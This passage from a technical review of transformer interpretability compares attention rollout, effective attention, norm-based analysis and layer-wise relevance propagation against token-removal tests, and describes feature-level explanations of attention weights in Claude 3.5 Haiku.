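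Abnar and Zuidema warn that in GPT-type models both methods would favour the first tokens, because later tokens can always attend to them. Attention sinks make this bias extreme. If every later token gave the first one 57% of its attention in each of 12 layers, only 0.715¹², or 1.8%, of the rollout would be left for the rest of the text.

*AtMan* (2023) reports poor results for rollout in a generative model of this kind. On passages from the question-answering dataset SQuAD, an adapted version of rollout had a mean average precision of 23.1%. The paper's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output, reached 73.7%.

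### Different weights, same output

If a head's vectors *f(x)* are single numbers, and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) give an output of 2. The weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) also give 2, although the middle token's weight is only a sixth as large. The output alone therefore isn't enough to determine which weights the head used.

Brunner and colleagues proved that this happens in any head when the text is long enough. With *n* tokens, the head has *n* weights for each row. Its output has only as many independent numbers as its value vectors have entries, *d*, and the weights must also add up to 1. That leaves at least

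$$n - d - 1$$

directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output. In BERT-base, *d* is 64, so a passage of 128 tokens leaves at least 63. The weights must also stay positive, but softmax weights are never exactly zero, so there is always room for a small change.

The argument resembles Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights in recurrent networks, but it applies to a single transformer head and keeps that head's output exactly the same, so everything computed after it also stays the same.

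To correct for this, Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a part that affects the output, which they call effective attention, and a part that the value vectors cancel. In the example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, (0.143, 0.286, 0.429). These numbers add up to 0.857, so they are no longer shares, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version whose rows still add up to 1. In the example, this version gives each token one third.

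On Clark and colleagues' passages, effective attention was identical to raw attention up to 64 tokens and became less similar as the texts got longer. The large peak for the separator in BERT's middle layers disappeared from effective attention. Kobayashi and colleagues reached the same conclusion by measuring vector lengths, which makes it more credible.

A head can't produce every possible set of weights, because its weights have to come from its queries and keys. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts an alternative set only if the head could generate it this way. This makes the problem smaller than the formula suggests, much as Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection did for recurrent networks.

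MAMA processes single sentences, which seldom have more than 65 tokens, so the proof gives little reason to doubt its weights. The proof matters more for current models that process thousands of tokens at once. The heads in Qiu and colleagues' larger models, for example, have value vectors with 128 entries, while the models' training texts have 4,096 tokens.

### Do the corrected measures match ablation?

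*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with the effect of removing one token at a time. The models were versions of BERT-base trained to classify single sentences from film reviews (SST) or whole reviews (IMDB).

Two of the measures are forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back to the words without changing the total. In an ordinary layer, each input receives a share of the score, called its relevance, in proportion to what it contributed. If a neuron has a relevance of 20 and its value of 10 came from contributions of 7 and 3, its inputs receive 14 and 6.

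Attention is harder because it multiplies the weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP assigns half of the relevance to each, then traces the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as fixed and passes all the relevance to the value vectors.

The first two columns of results are correlations with the effect of removing single tokens. For the other two, You and colleagues removed tokens in order of importance and measured how much more this hurt the prediction than removing them in the opposite order:

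| Measure | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal in order, SST | Removal in order, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Removing single tokens | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

Rollout's correlations are close to zero, far below the 0.71 that Abnar and Zuidema found. One likely reason is that their small model learned a single grammatical task in which few words matter. Another is that removing a word can raise or lower a review's score, but rollout is never negative, so it can't show the direction of the change.

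CP-LRP does best overall, although it doesn't account for how the model computes its attention weights. Replacing AttnLRP's rule with CP-LRP's helped most in the middle and later layers. You et al. suspect the cause is AttnLRP's linear approximation of the softmax, which can miss the large effect of removing a token.

They also found a more basic flaw in the halving rule, which is that its explanation depends on how the calculation is written. Suppose a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If it multiplies 2 and 3 first, the three numbers receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The result is 24 either way, and setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces it to zero.

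The last row of the table shows that when You and colleagues removed many tokens in order from whole reviews, the ranking from single removals scored only 3.14, less than half the score of either form of LRP. Long reviews probably contain the kind of redundancy that Serrano and Smith described, so a low correlation with single removals doesn't always mean that the measure is poor.

For DistilBERT, *Order in the Court* also used rollout as its attention measure. Rollout's average rank correlation with the five other methods was 0.17, but those five correlated even less with one another, averaging 0.11.

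You et al. did not test norm-based analysis or effective attention, so the evidence for these two methods comes mainly from the word-alignment experiment and from the agreement between their results on the separator.

### Why does a head attend where it does?

All these corrections start from the attention weights that a model has computed. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic's interpretability team, explain the weights themselves. They first break each hidden state down into features, directions in the vector that correspond to recognisable concepts, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The score that a head computes before the softmax is a product of query and key, so it equals a sum over pairs of features:

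$$\text{score} = \sum_{a,b} (\text{feature } a \text{ at the query}) \cdot W_{QK} \cdot (\text{feature } b \text{ at the key})$$

Here *W_QK* combines the head's query and key matrices. Listing the largest terms shows which concepts made the head attend to a token. The head loading, a second calculation, estimates how much each head contributed to a later feature. It multiplies the attention weight by what the head's value and output matrices pass on, so a large weight alone doesn't produce a large loading.

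In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about visits to "Aunt Sally" and then continues a second sentence that ends in "Aunt". The heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to two features, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the second feature at "Sally", but only in computing these heads' attention weights, the model stopped copying the name and predicted other typical names for aunts.

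In the example most relevant to factual knowledge, the model answers whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the colour fits, and another group if it doesn't. Kamath and colleagues replaced the "yellow" feature with "red" in the queries of these heads. Attention moved from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

This is good evidence that what a model has learned about the world can affect its attention weights, as Wang and colleagues supposed. But their reductions could hide this effect. Suppose that for "yellow" a head of the first group gives "banana" a weight of 0.6 and a head of the second gives it 0.1, and that the weights are swapped for "red". The mean is then 0.35 and the maximum 0.6 for both words.

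The method doesn't yet fully explain attention weights. It explains one token's score at a time, but the softmax makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores too, so explaining a weight may also require knowing why the head did not attend to other tokens. Finding those reasons still takes manual inspection. Kamath and colleagues also had to intervene on about 3 to 10% of all heads to change the "Sally" prediction, probably because other heads took over when only a few stopped attending. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents another method for finding the features that make a head attend to a particular token.
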